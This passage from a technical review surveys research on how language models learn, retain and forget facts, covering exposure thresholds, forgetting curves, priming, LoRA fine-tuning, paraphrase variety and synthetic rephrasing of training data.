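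This smooth curve is consistent with the jumps in the biography experiments. Gaber and colleagues' smaller models have 360 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens. A fact with 20 exposures appears about once per 360 million tokens, which is close to the threshold for the model with 410 million parameters. A fact with 300 exposures is 15 times as frequent. Most of the curve therefore covers frequencies well above the threshold, where the capacity argument predicts no jump.

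### Do the jumps depend on the measure?

The studies consistently found that a larger model can learn from fewer exposures, but their results differ on the effect of a larger corpus. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of duplicates was less effective in a larger corpus, while Lv and colleagues found that models retained the inserted facts better when they trained on more text. Lv and colleagues used exposure counts of up to 10,000, so a larger corpus may have helped by making the repeated text a smaller share of training. The larger corpus may also have made the real facts easier to guess.

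The numbers of Gu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues are roughly compatible. Sixteen duplicates in 100 billion tokens is one per 6 billion tokens, which is about 16 times rarer than the threshold for the 410-million-parameter model. The model that memorised those duplicates is about 20 times as large, and by the power law it could learn texts about 30 times rarer. The comparison is only rough, because the larger model had most of the biography in its prompt.

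Only Gu and colleagues report a sudden jump from recalling almost no facts to recalling most of them. They scored exact matches, which can make gradual learning look sudden, but this is unlikely to explain the whole jump from 2% to 71%. If each answer had three tokens and the model had the same independent chance of getting each one right, accuracy per token would still have risen from 27% to 89% between 80 and 89 exposures. Accuracy on majors, which have only 100 possible values, was about 5% just below the jump, so the model had learned only a little about them by then. The researchers do not report the loss on the biographies, which could show an earlier and smoother change.

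In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the number of exposures at which memorisation appears depends on how it is measured. The 8-billion-parameter model's loss on Wikipedia passages differed clearly from its loss on unseen passages after 4 duplicates, but the model did not reproduce more of them word for word until 16. Accuracy on trivia questions inserted with their answers began to rise after a single exposure.

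A long plateau, like the one Zucchet and colleagues found with biographies alone, could also cause a jump that appears on every measure. If training stops after a fixed number of tokens, a small difference in frequency can determine whether a model leaves the plateau before training ends. Gu and colleagues also found jumps when they mixed in worked examples of calculating a line's slope, with new numbers each time. That task has hardly any individual facts to store, so a delay in learning may explain these jumps better than a shortage of space in the model.

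But the plateau would have to be extremely long. The 70-million-parameter model was still near zero after about 3,200 exposures per person at a 20% mixing ratio, whereas the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' standard run ended in fewer than 32. Ordinary text would have to be the main cause of such a delay, as it is the cause in the capacity argument. The two explanations differ on whether the model would eventually learn the biographies with enough training.

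## Adding invented entities to a partly trained model

In the pretraining experiments above, the invented people were in the data from the first step. A researcher who instead adds them to a partly trained model can observe the effect of a single exposure, as Chang and colleagues did with OLMo. The gain from each exposure partly fades before the next one, so the spacing of exposures matters as well as their number.

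### Following a passage through training

Chang and colleagues used versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the learning-rate schedule and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns each batch of text into a parameter update. Training then continued much as before. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens.

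The 120 inserted passages are about things that do not exist. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a prime minister called Zorgon and his deputy Calidus. The researchers inserted 40 of the passages ten times each, 100 training steps apart, with identical wording. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but with new wording each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. After these 1,000 steps, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

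They tested each passage with 15 incomplete sentences, 1,800 in all, and measured the probability of the missing final phrase after every training step. The sentences test three depths of learning:

- Memorisation sentences come word for word from the passage, such as one that ends with "significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership".
- Semantic generalisation sentences reword the memorisation sentences but keep the same final phrase.
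- Compositional generalisation sentences combine several parts of the passage. In one, the model has to name the Mars–Ganymede Pact as the result of diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have the models generate answers. Their results therefore show how exposures change the probability a model assigns to a fact, but not how many exposures the model needs before it can answer a question.

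### Effectivity and retainability

The probability of the final phrase peaks some steps after an exposure because the optimiser uses momentum. Each update includes part of the previous ones, so a passage continues to influence the parameters for a while. Chang and colleagues took the highest value within 50 steps of each exposure as its peak. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar delay in an experiment that replaced whole batches at nine points of a pretraining run. The loss on a replacement batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model had trained on it, and then rose slowly.

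Effectivity is the gain from one exposure. If ℓ is the log-probability of the final phrase, the effectivity of exposure *i* is

*E*(*i*) = ℓ(peak after exposure *i*) − ℓ(just before exposure *i*)

Retainability is the fraction of the total gain from all exposures that is left *t* steps after the last peak:

*R*(*t*) = [ℓ(*t* steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

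For example, suppose the log-probability of a phrase is −8.0 before the first exposure and −7.8 at the first peak. The effectivity is 0.2, so the phrase has become about 22% more probable. If the log-probability peaks at −7.0 after the tenth exposure and later falls to −7.6, the model has kept 0.4 of a total gain of 1.0, so the retainability is 40%.

Effectivity was highest for the first exposure and roughly constant after that. It was highest for memorisation, lower for semantic generalisation, and lowest for compositional generalisation. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, even at the same initial learning rate.

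More pretraining did not increase effectivity. The result was the same when the researchers trained all three checkpoints at one constant learning rate, so the lower rates at later checkpoints do not explain it. They suggest that models trained on more text know more because they have had more exposures to more facts, not because they learn more from each exposure. This is compatible with the early plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed, since a model has probably passed that plateau long before it has processed 170 billion tokens.

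### How quickly the gains fade

Chang and colleagues found that retainability fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. They call the slope of this decline the decay constant, which is the fraction of the total gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

Duplicates produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, but those gains faded faster, and the two groups ended at a similar level. For memorisation in the larger model at the middle checkpoint, the decay constant was 0.25 for duplicates and 0.21 for paraphrases. The order was reversed in the smaller model at the same stage (0.24 and 0.26), and the constants were equal in the larger model with a batch of 128 sequences (both 0.31). Each group had its own 40 passages, so part of any difference may come from the passages. The evidence that paraphrasing slows forgetting is therefore moderate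 at best.

Gains from duplicates faded more slowly at the last checkpoint of the larger model, where the constant for memorisation was 0.20. Chang and colleagues attribute this slower fading to the lower learning rate, because it disappeared when they held the rate fixed. A lower rate makes smaller updates, which disturb less of what the model has already stored.

The learning rate can also hide forgetting if the model is tested only at the end of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a run of OLMo 2 in which documents inserted early and late had almost the same effect on the final model. The late documents' effect had less time to fade, but it was also smaller to begin with because they were inserted at a low learning rate. When the researchers tracked each document from its insertion, they found that most of its effect had disappeared. This underestimates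 the loss, because their first measurement came 495 updates after insertion on average and missed the peak.

### The learnability threshold

If nothing is left of a gain by the time of the next exposure, the model has to start again from the same level. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which gains can still accumulate the learnability threshold. They estimate it by extending the fitted line to the point where retainability reaches zero. If *a* is the decay constant and *τ* is that point, the line is

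*R*(*t*) = *a* × log₁₀(*τ* / *t*)

The paper's appendix gives the threshold *τ* as a logarithm of the number of tokens without stating the base. For memorisation of duplicates at the middle checkpoint, the value is 11.02. The base must be 10, because with a natural logarithm the threshold would be 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single batch, and the gains lasted for more than 1,000 steps. The threshold is therefore 10^11.02, or about 105 billion tokens, which is 25,000 steps at 4.2 million tokens per batch.

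With a decay constant of 0.25, the line predicts that the model keeps 60% of its gain after 100 steps, 31% after 1,500 and none after 25,000. The table below shows the same conversion for other results from the larger model at the middle checkpoint.

| Batch size | Test | Texts | Decay constant | Threshold in tokens | Threshold in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Memorisation | Duplicates | 0.25 | 105 billion | 25,000 |
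| 2,048 | Memorisation | Paraphrases | 0.21 | 234 billion | 56,000 |
| 2,048 | Semantic generalisation | Duplicates | 0.25 | 95 billion | 23,000 |
| 2,048 | Semantic generalisation | Paraphrases | 0.23 | 87 billion | 21,000 |
| 128 | Memorisation | Duplicates | 0.31 | 2.8 billion | 11,000 |
| 128 | Memorisation | Paraphrases | 0.31 | 2.8 billion | 11,000 |

Paraphrases more than double the threshold for memorisation but slightly lower it for semantic generalisation. This is surprising, because one would expect varied wording to help most when the test sentence is also reworded. The differences are so irregular that the individual thresholds are probably accurate only to within a factor of a few.

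When each batch contains 16 times fewer tokens, the threshold for duplicates falls by a factor of 2.3 in training steps. The drop in tokens is larger, from 105 billion to 2.8 billion, or a factor of 37, because each step also processes fewer tokens. The researchers restarted the optimiser for the small-batch runs, which may account for some of the drop in steps. Effectivity was higher with small batches, probably because the inserted passage made up a larger share of each update.

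The fitted line also gives a rough idea of how spacing affects accumulation. Suppose each exposure adds a gain of *E*, and a fraction *R*(*T*) of the total survives the interval *T* until the next one. The total just after an exposure then approaches

*E* / (1 − *R*(*T*))

With the figures for duplicates, the total gain levels off at 2.5 times the gain from one exposure when exposures are 100 steps apart, 1.5 times at 1,000 steps and 1.1 times at 10,000. Nothing changes suddenly at a spacing of 25,000 steps, because gains have almost stopped accumulating at much shorter spacings. Chang and colleagues instead expect the gains for facts that appear often enough to keep accumulating until the model can produce those facts. This calculation probably underestimates accumulation, since older gains should fade more slowly than new ones. Still, a fact could appear more often than the threshold and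 never become probable enough for the model to answer with it.

### Objections to the threshold

The threshold of 25,000 steps, where the line reaches zero, is an extrapolation from the roughly 1,500 steps over which Chang and colleagues measured forgetting. If the decay constant rose from 0.25 to 0.30 after 1,500 steps, the threshold would be about 16,000 steps, and if it fell to 0.20, about 50,000.

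It's also uncertain whether the gain ever reaches zero. The paper describes forgetting as a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is a logarithmic curve, which crosses zero. If forgetting did follow a power law, the gain would approach zero without reaching it, so there would be no threshold. A power law that matches the line at 100 and 1,500 steps would still leave 15% of the gain after 25,000 steps.

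Chang and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimate because it comes from a controlled experiment. They expect the threshold to vary between types of fact, depending on how many similar facts the training data contains and whether the facts change over time.

Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't establish how often a fact must appear before a model can answer a question about it. Extending the power law of Gu and colleagues from 410 million to 7 billion parameters suggests that the larger model would begin to answer correctly about people who appear once per 10 billion tokens, about ten times as often as the threshold of once per 105 billion. The gap is plausible because a model needs less exposure to retain a trace of a fact than to recall it, but the extrapolation is long and the two experiments used different texts and tests.

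### Facts that conflict with common knowledge

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, found that some facts last much longer than a steady decline would suggest. They inserted texts while fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, on a dataset of instructions and responses. They invented five facts that contradict common knowledge, including that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet.

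The researchers made 200 phrasings of each fact and showed them to the model either all together at the start or at intervals over 5,000 steps. With both schedules, the model could still predict unexpected words such as "Uranus" and "toilet" 10,000 steps after the last exposure. With only 50 or 10 exposures, forgetting was fast at first and then levelled off, and the model could still predict some of the words after 10,000 steps. One exposure every 1,200 steps was enough for the model to predict all of them.

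These results differ less from those of Chang and colleagues than they appear to. Sun and colleagues trained on two examples at a time, so each exposure made up half a batch, compared with 1 sequence in 2,048 for OLMo. Their 10,000 steps covered only 20,000 examples, while 1,500 steps of OLMo training covered about 3 million sequences. They also tested whether the model could continue texts like those in training, so the facts were memorised but not necessarily extractable. The levelling off is still some evidence that forgetting can slow before the whole gain disappears.

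How long the model retained a text depended on its content. Sun and colleagues wrote an ordinary version of each fact, which used the same unusual words in sentences that made sense, and another with the words in random order. The model forgot both faster than the version that contradicted common knowledge. With only five facts, it's hard to know which property of the texts caused this difference. An invented birthplace is plausible but hard to guess, so it falls between the ordinary and the contradictory texts. We can't tell from these results how long a model would retain it.

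### How a new fact spreads to unrelated answers

After training on the text about Uranus, the model also used the number 79 when asked how fast mammals run and how far they travel. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this effect, which they call priming, with 1,320 texts in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They trained a model on one text at a time, for 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. After learning that joy is associated with vermilion, a model sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin.

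The priming score compares the probability of the keyword before and after training:

*S* = average of [*P*(keyword after training) / *P*(keyword before training)]

The average is over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A probability can rise a hundredfold and still be small, so a high score does not mean that the model usually gives the wrong answer.

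The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in the training text. Priming usually followed when the model gave the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and there was very little above that threshold. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three exposures, 20 steps apart, were enough to produce this pattern. To check whether the surprise caused the priming, the researchers rewrote 48 texts to introduce the keyword more gradually. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts.

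One possible explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger change in probability, and part of this change spreads to other prompts. Priming increased along with memorisation during the first few updates in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

Priming can distort measurements of the effect of exposure. If training on Anya's biography makes "Princeton" a more probable birthplace for everyone, its probability after her name will rise even if the model has learned nothing about her. A researcher can estimate this effect by measuring how much the probability of "Princeton" rises for people with no exposures. The risk is probably greater for an invented word such as Hoibalbali, which starts with a far lower probability than a familiar city.

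*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 on biographies of 250 or 1,000 invented people and tested whether the model still recalled 422 real facts. The paper used employers, birth cities and other attributes whose first tokens differed from those of the real answers, so that if the model answered a question about a real fact with something from the new biographies, the answer couldn't count as correct by accident.

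### Fine-tuning at different exposure counts

A model fine-tuned only on one new fact can learn to answer direct questions about it after a few dozen exposures. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one invented fact at a time with a batch size of one, so 24 steps gave 24 exposures. When they repeated the statements for 192 steps, accuracy stayed high on questions that asked for the fact, but did not consistently improve on questions that required the model to apply it or combine it with other knowledge. More repetition therefore did not make up for a lack of varied wording.

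Studies that add paraphrases often change the exposure count at the same time. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) describes training a model for ten passes on real facts it did not know, with zero, one or ten paraphrases added to each question. Each fact therefore had 10, 20 or 110 exposures.

Published learning rates differ widely, partly because the training methods differ. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, while LoRA trains only a small addition to each selected weight matrix. This addition is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width, called the rank, determines the number of new parameters. O'Neill and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA with rank 16 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. The LoRA study with added paraphrases used rank 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻³.

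Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*. They took real data about 14 small cities from the public map OpenStreetMap and replaced every name with a code. A typical question asks what type of place POI-TRAIN-002699 is, and the answer is a restaurant. With each method, they trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions for 100 passes, so each question had 100 exposures. They used QLoRA instead of ordinary LoRA. QLoRA stores the original parameters at lower precision to save memory.

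The table below shows accuracy on 900 reworded questions about the same facts, and how much of the original model's average score on five general tests was kept, as a share of that score. For each method, the results come from the checkpoints whose accuracy on those questions was closest to 95%.

| Method | Learning rate | Accuracy on new wordings | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 76.1% | 96.9% |
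| QLoRA, rank 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Accuracy rose sharply between rank 8 and rank 16, but at rank 64 the model lost most of its general ability without learning more facts. In a smaller experiment with ordinary LoRA on Qwen3-1.7B, raising the rank from 8 to 32 also increased accuracy on new wordings from 76% to 86% but lowered the average score on the general tests from 57% to 40%. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) reports that models with low-rank adapters struggled to recall every number in an artificial phone book after standard fine-tuning.

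The table doesn't show that full fine-tuning is worse at teaching facts, because its learning rate was ten times lower than LoRA's and Zheng and colleagues had tried only two rates for it. They acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from differences in precision and optimisation. O'Neill and colleagues tried to control for this by choosing a rate for full fine-tuning that gave about the same accuracy as LoRA after one fact. With the rates matched, training on repeated statements produced the same large gap under both methods between stating a fact and using it. The learning rate and the size of the resulting update may matter more than whether the update is low-rank.

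Later fine-tuning can quickly undo what the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on twenty facts, one after another. At the end, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. To find out whether the wording of the earlier or the later facts was responsible, they trained models on one fact and then on ten others, changing the wording of each part separately.

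| First fact | Ten later facts | Accuracy on the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statements | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

Varying the wording of the first fact made no clear difference to how well the model retained it, but varying the wording of the later facts helped the model retain the first. O'Neill and colleagues found that repeating a single sentence changes the parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples, which may be one reason.

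Training continued for at most 456 steps after the first of the twenty facts was learned, whereas the fabricated facts of Sun and colleagues partly survived 10,000 steps. The two studies used different models, learning rates and tests, but the text that followed the facts probably matters too. Sun and colleagues continued training on general instructions, while O'Neill and colleagues continued with more invented facts in the same format. When O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about an earlier fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later.

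## How much variety of wording is needed

Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when each person had five biographies instead of one, with both the wording and the order of the sentences varied. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on versions with only one of these changes. They tested every version on people left out of fine-tuning.

The examples below have three facts instead of six, in simplified wording.

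| Version | Example of a training text | Texts per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, same order for everyone | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She grew up in Princeton, NJ. She worked at Meta Platforms. | 1 | 9.7% |
| One text, random order | Anya Briar Forger grew up in Princeton, NJ. She worked at Meta Platforms. She was born on October 2, 1996. | 1 | 4.4% |
| One wording in five random orders | The text above, and four more orders of the same sentences | 5 | 70% |
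| Five wordings, same order | The birthday of Anya Briar Forger is October 2, 1996. Her home town is Princeton, NJ. She built a career at Meta Platforms. (And four more wordings) | 5 | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | Anya Briar Forger built a career at Meta Platforms. Her birthday is October 2, 1996. Her home town is Princeton, NJ. (And four more) | 5 | 96.6% |
| One text with full names | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. Anya Briar Forger grew up in Princeton, NJ. Anya Briar Forger worked at Meta Platforms. | 1 | above 9.7% |

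Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. If the order is fixed, the model can still predict the employer from the facts before it, even when the wording changes. Reordering changes which facts come before the employer, so only the name always comes before it.

In five random orders, a given fact has a 60% chance of coming directly after the name at least once. The 96.6% for five shuffled wordings is far higher, so the model must also have linked Anya's name to many facts that never came directly after it. The work city was the hardest attribute to extract across the bioS versions. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the city's dependence on the employer, since the model can predict the city more easily from the employer than from the name whenever the employer comes first.

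Other kinds of variety helped too. Accuracy rose to about 40% when the researchers used translation into French to vary the sentences, and it was higher with five texts per person than with two.

### Why a single random order hurts

Shuffling the sentences of each person's single text once adds no variety for that person. Anya's sentences are in a different order from other people's, but the model sees them in the same order every time, so it can memorise her text through the same shortcuts as before.

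Random order also loses the one advantage of the fixed order, in which the birthday always follows the name. With the fixed order, the 33% accuracy on birthdays accounts for 5.5 points of the 9.7% average over six attributes. In random order, the birthday comes first for only one person in six, so most birthday questions in fine-tuning concern people whose birthday the model has not linked to their name. The model therefore probably learns to memorise answers instead of looking them up. This explanation is an inference, since Allen-Zhu and Li say only that random order makes the facts harder to extract. The resulting accuracy of 4.4% is close to the 2.7% from always making the best blind guess.

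### Variety at a fixed number of exposures

With the same amount of training, every version with pronouns included about 540 exposures to each person, so the exposure count can't explain the differences in accuracy.

Full names helped even though they made the biographies longer and so reduced the exposure count. If a name takes four more tokens than a pronoun, a biography grows from 73 to 93 tokens, and the same amount of training gives each person only about 420 exposures.

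However, the experiment isolates the effect of variety at only one exposure count. It doesn't show whether a person with 20 exposures also needs five wordings, or how many exposures a person with five wordings needs. Repeating a single text more often is not a substitute for variety, since the larger model still failed after 1,350 exposures.

Mixed training adds questions about other people to pretraining, and can partly replace varied biographies. With mixed training, accuracy was already high with one biography per person, and varying the biographies made little further difference.

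Whether varied wording helps also depends on the training task. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, for nearly twice as many steps. It did well on birthdays and majors but had trouble with the other attributes, even when trained on varied biographies. When "Bellevue" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the model can predict it from the state beside it without using the person's name. The month, day and year of a birthday don't predict one another, so the model has to link them to the name.

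### How well-described people affect everyone else

Varied texts about some people can also help a model answer questions about people who have only one text each. Allen-Zhu and Li started with people who had one shuffled biography each and added 100,000 others, whom they call celebrities, with five shuffled biographies each. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on the original people from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the model was fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. In bioR, accuracy on the original people rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

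The original people actually had fewer exposures in the combined training data. Their texts made up only one in six biographies. If the run had the 80,000 steps that the appendix gives for bioS training, each of them had about 90 exposures instead of 540. (The appendix assigns the one-sixth share to the celebrities, but this must be a slip, because the celebrities have five texts each.)

A model can best predict a celebrity's employer across five different biographies by using the name, because all five include it. Once the model has learned to do this, it seems to store facts about other people in the same way, and probes of its hidden states support this explanation.

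General text did not have the same effect. In a control experiment with bioR, half of the training text came from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies. The model's English improved, but it still had trouble answering questions about the invented people. If training ran for the usual length, each person had about 510 exposures in this control, compared with about 170 in the run with celebrities.

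Similar formatting also matters. The celebrities' biographies helped less when the original people's sentences were in a fixed order, or when only the original people's texts repeated the full name. When both groups of bioR biographies repeated the full name, accuracy on the original people reached 82.2%.

The exposure threshold for an entity therefore depends on the texts about other entities as well as its own. For a person with one text in random order, the model needs more than 540 exposures to reach 50% accuracy in one bioS population and probably fewer than 90 in the other. Researchers who report a threshold should also report how many of the other people have varied texts and whether those texts have the same format.

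### Facts learned by rote in a pretrained model

A pretrained model has already trained on varied texts about millions of people, so it may need less variety for each new person. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They took pretrained models, trained them on pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", and only then taught them what the token meant.

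One experiment used 100 invented facts for each of five relations, including mothers, authors and capitals. Qwen2.5-1.5B first trained on all the facts for 20 passes. It then trained for one pass on half of them, written as questions and answers with a single question wording per relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" This second stage raised accuracy on ten new wordings from 36% to 76%.

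For the author relation, Wu and colleagues also varied the number of passes in the first stage. Each pass gives one exposure per pair.

| Exposures by rote | Accuracy when the prompt uses the meaningless token | Accuracy with new question wordings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The last column covers all 100 facts, including the 50 from fine-tuning. That inflates the scores, but probably not by much. After 10 rote exposures and eight passes of fine-tuning on one fact, the model still answered 75% of the newly worded questions correctly. Wu and colleagues found that repeating the pairs more often improved the later answers. If rote learning made facts inaccessible, one would expect more repetition to make those answers worse. All eight models they tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially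 in the second stage.

The rote texts don't state the facts, though. For example, "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" doesn't mention that Cody Ross is a mother. The model learns to link the two names from these texts, and learns what the link means during fine-tuning. The link can take on more than one meaning. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 pairs with an abusive relationship between the two people, it extended this relationship to the other 50 pairs and still answered questions about mothers correctly.

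The scoring was also more lenient than in the bioS experiments. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens.

### Why rote learning worked here but not in bioS

The rote experiment started from a pretrained model and also used a different kind of text. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", the answer comes almost directly after the name, with no other facts from which to predict it. In a fixed biography, this is true only of the birthday.

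*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to tell these two explanations apart. GPT-4o wrote an overview, a product catalogue and a financial report for each of 23 invented companies. After continued pretraining on these documents and fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 4.2% of the questions about the companies correctly. The model had the benefit of pretraining, but the documents contained many facts in a fixed order.

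| Starting model | Answer directly after the name | Answer after other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% (birthdays in bioS) | Close to zero (most other bioS attributes) |
| Pretrained | 76% (names learned by rote) | 4.2% (company documents) |

If pretraining were enough, both results in the bottom row should be high. The low score for the company documents suggests that the position of the answer matters too. But the experiments differ in other ways. Ovadia and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model on questions about companies, and they used GPT-4o to grade the answers strictly.

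A fairer test would train a pretrained model on fixed biographies and use the held-out-people test. Allen-Zhu and Li say a later study by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results for the pretrained Llama-7B, so even pretrained models still seem to need varied wording in longer texts.

Earlier training can still help with short statements. In the experiment on invented capitals described earlier, only the model that had already trained on other capitals in varied forms could give the new ones in response to a list-style prompt. Having learned similar facts in several forms evidently lets a model make better use of a single wording, at least when the text links the name and answer directly.

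### Short statements and longer documents

Models learned less from Kirchenbauer and colleagues' outlines of invented events than from longer documents. This suggests that a list of short facts is not the best training text, even if position is very important.

However, rapid repetition may be the reason. Invented text made up 5% of the training samples in every run and came from only about 66 outlines. When the researchers raised the share to 50% or 100% in other experiments, the models memorised the texts without any visible period of more general learning.

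Ovadia and colleagues found the opposite with short statements about the invented companies. Their method extracts individual facts from the documents, makes sure each fact names the company, paraphrases it, and uses each paraphrase as the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about [company]." The table shows how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 690 open-ended questions after different kinds of training.

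| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Original documents | 4.2% |
| 100 rephrased versions of each document | 17.7% |
| Texts about relations between things named in the documents | 53.5% |
| Paraphrased single facts as answers to requests | 81.8% |

The model learned little from the 100 rephrased versions, even though they used ten different prompts and so varied much more than five bioS biographies. A rephrased document can still present the same facts in much the same order, and it doesn't have to repeat the company's name with each one. Putting the name in each statement resembles the full-name version of bioS.

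But the most successful training text was also the most similar to the test, because both consisted of requests and answers. Ovadia and colleagues changed the length of the texts, the position of the name and the format together, so their result shows that short statements can work well, but not which of these changes made the difference.

### Where returns flatten

For short facts in a pretrained model, most of the benefit comes from the first few wordings. The table below gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy after 20 passes of rote learning in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Each question wording applies to a whole relation, and the test uses other wordings.

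| Facts used in fine-tuning, per relation | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 4 wordings | 8 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 88% | 83% | 81% | 89% |
| 50 | 76% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| 100 | 79% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Accuracy rose by 15 to 30 points with the second wording and then hardly changed. More wordings also meant more fine-tuning examples, so part of the increase may come from extra training. Fine-tuning without the rote stage reached about 90% accuracy with ten wordings, but needed twice as many training tokens.

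Ovadia and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases per fact and found that accuracy levelled off at about three. With a fixed number of passes, each paraphrase also adds exposures, so this is the point where increasing both together stopped helping. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that leaving out all news articles or all blog posts, which reduced the number of styles from five to four, made little difference to question-answering performance.

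For new models, only a rough estimate is possible. Five shuffled wordings brought accuracy in bioS close to its maximum, and probes suggest that two also come close. Without shuffling, five wordings were clearly not enough.

These small numbers don't apply to every batch size or type of text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* compares repetition, paraphrases and other kinds of rewriting on 36 real research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were new to the OLMo 2 models. With small batches, repeating a document helped up to about 20 exposures, whereas rotating it with nine paraphrases helped up to about 40. Paraphrases slightly harmed the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters.

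The advantage of paraphrases shrank with larger batches and had almost disappeared on inference tests at a batch size of 256. The paper suggests that this explains why paraphrases helped so much in bioS, with batches of 96 sequences, while Chang and colleagues found little lasting benefit with batches of 2,048. Batch size is probably not the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues gave each fact only ten exposures, too few for repetition to become harmful. Even in their runs with batches of 128, gains from paraphrases faded as quickly as gains from duplicates.

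Another experiment reproduced the 7-billion-parameter model's original pretraining conditions as closely as possible. Every version of the training text in the table below contained the same number of tokens about the documents.

| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
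| Originals, paraphrases, blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The differences between repetition and paraphrases are too small to interpret with 4,515 factual and 322 inference questions. The other kinds of text helped more, although they contained the tested phrases less often. They explained the material in new ways and added context, whereas the paraphrases mostly changed the wording. A stronger language model wrote these texts, but the paper reports that the benefit did not depend on how strong that model was. In a comparison of model sizes that used smaller batches, the benefit was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with size.

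Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, found a similar limit to rephrasing. They expanded 265 real articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 rephrased each text repeatedly. In the second, which they call EntiGraph, GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text and then wrote about how pairs and groups of three were related.

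They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the results and tested it on 4,609 four-option questions. Training on the original texts lowered its accuracy below the initial 39.5%. Rephrased texts raised accuracy, but so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the originals. With EntiGraph, accuracy reached 56.2% at 455 million tokens, or 350 times the original length. It grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no plateau within that range. The original model scored 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages with each question. In his later dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) still describes learning from small collections after pretraining as "highly data-inefficient".

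Yang and colleagues explain the growth with a simplified model. The entities are points, and the original texts state links between some of them. Each new text picks two entities at random and, if a chain of known links connects them, states the links from the first entity to every entity along the chain. The expected share of all possible links that the model knows after *t* new texts is approximately

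Acc(*t*) = *p* + *C* × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*)

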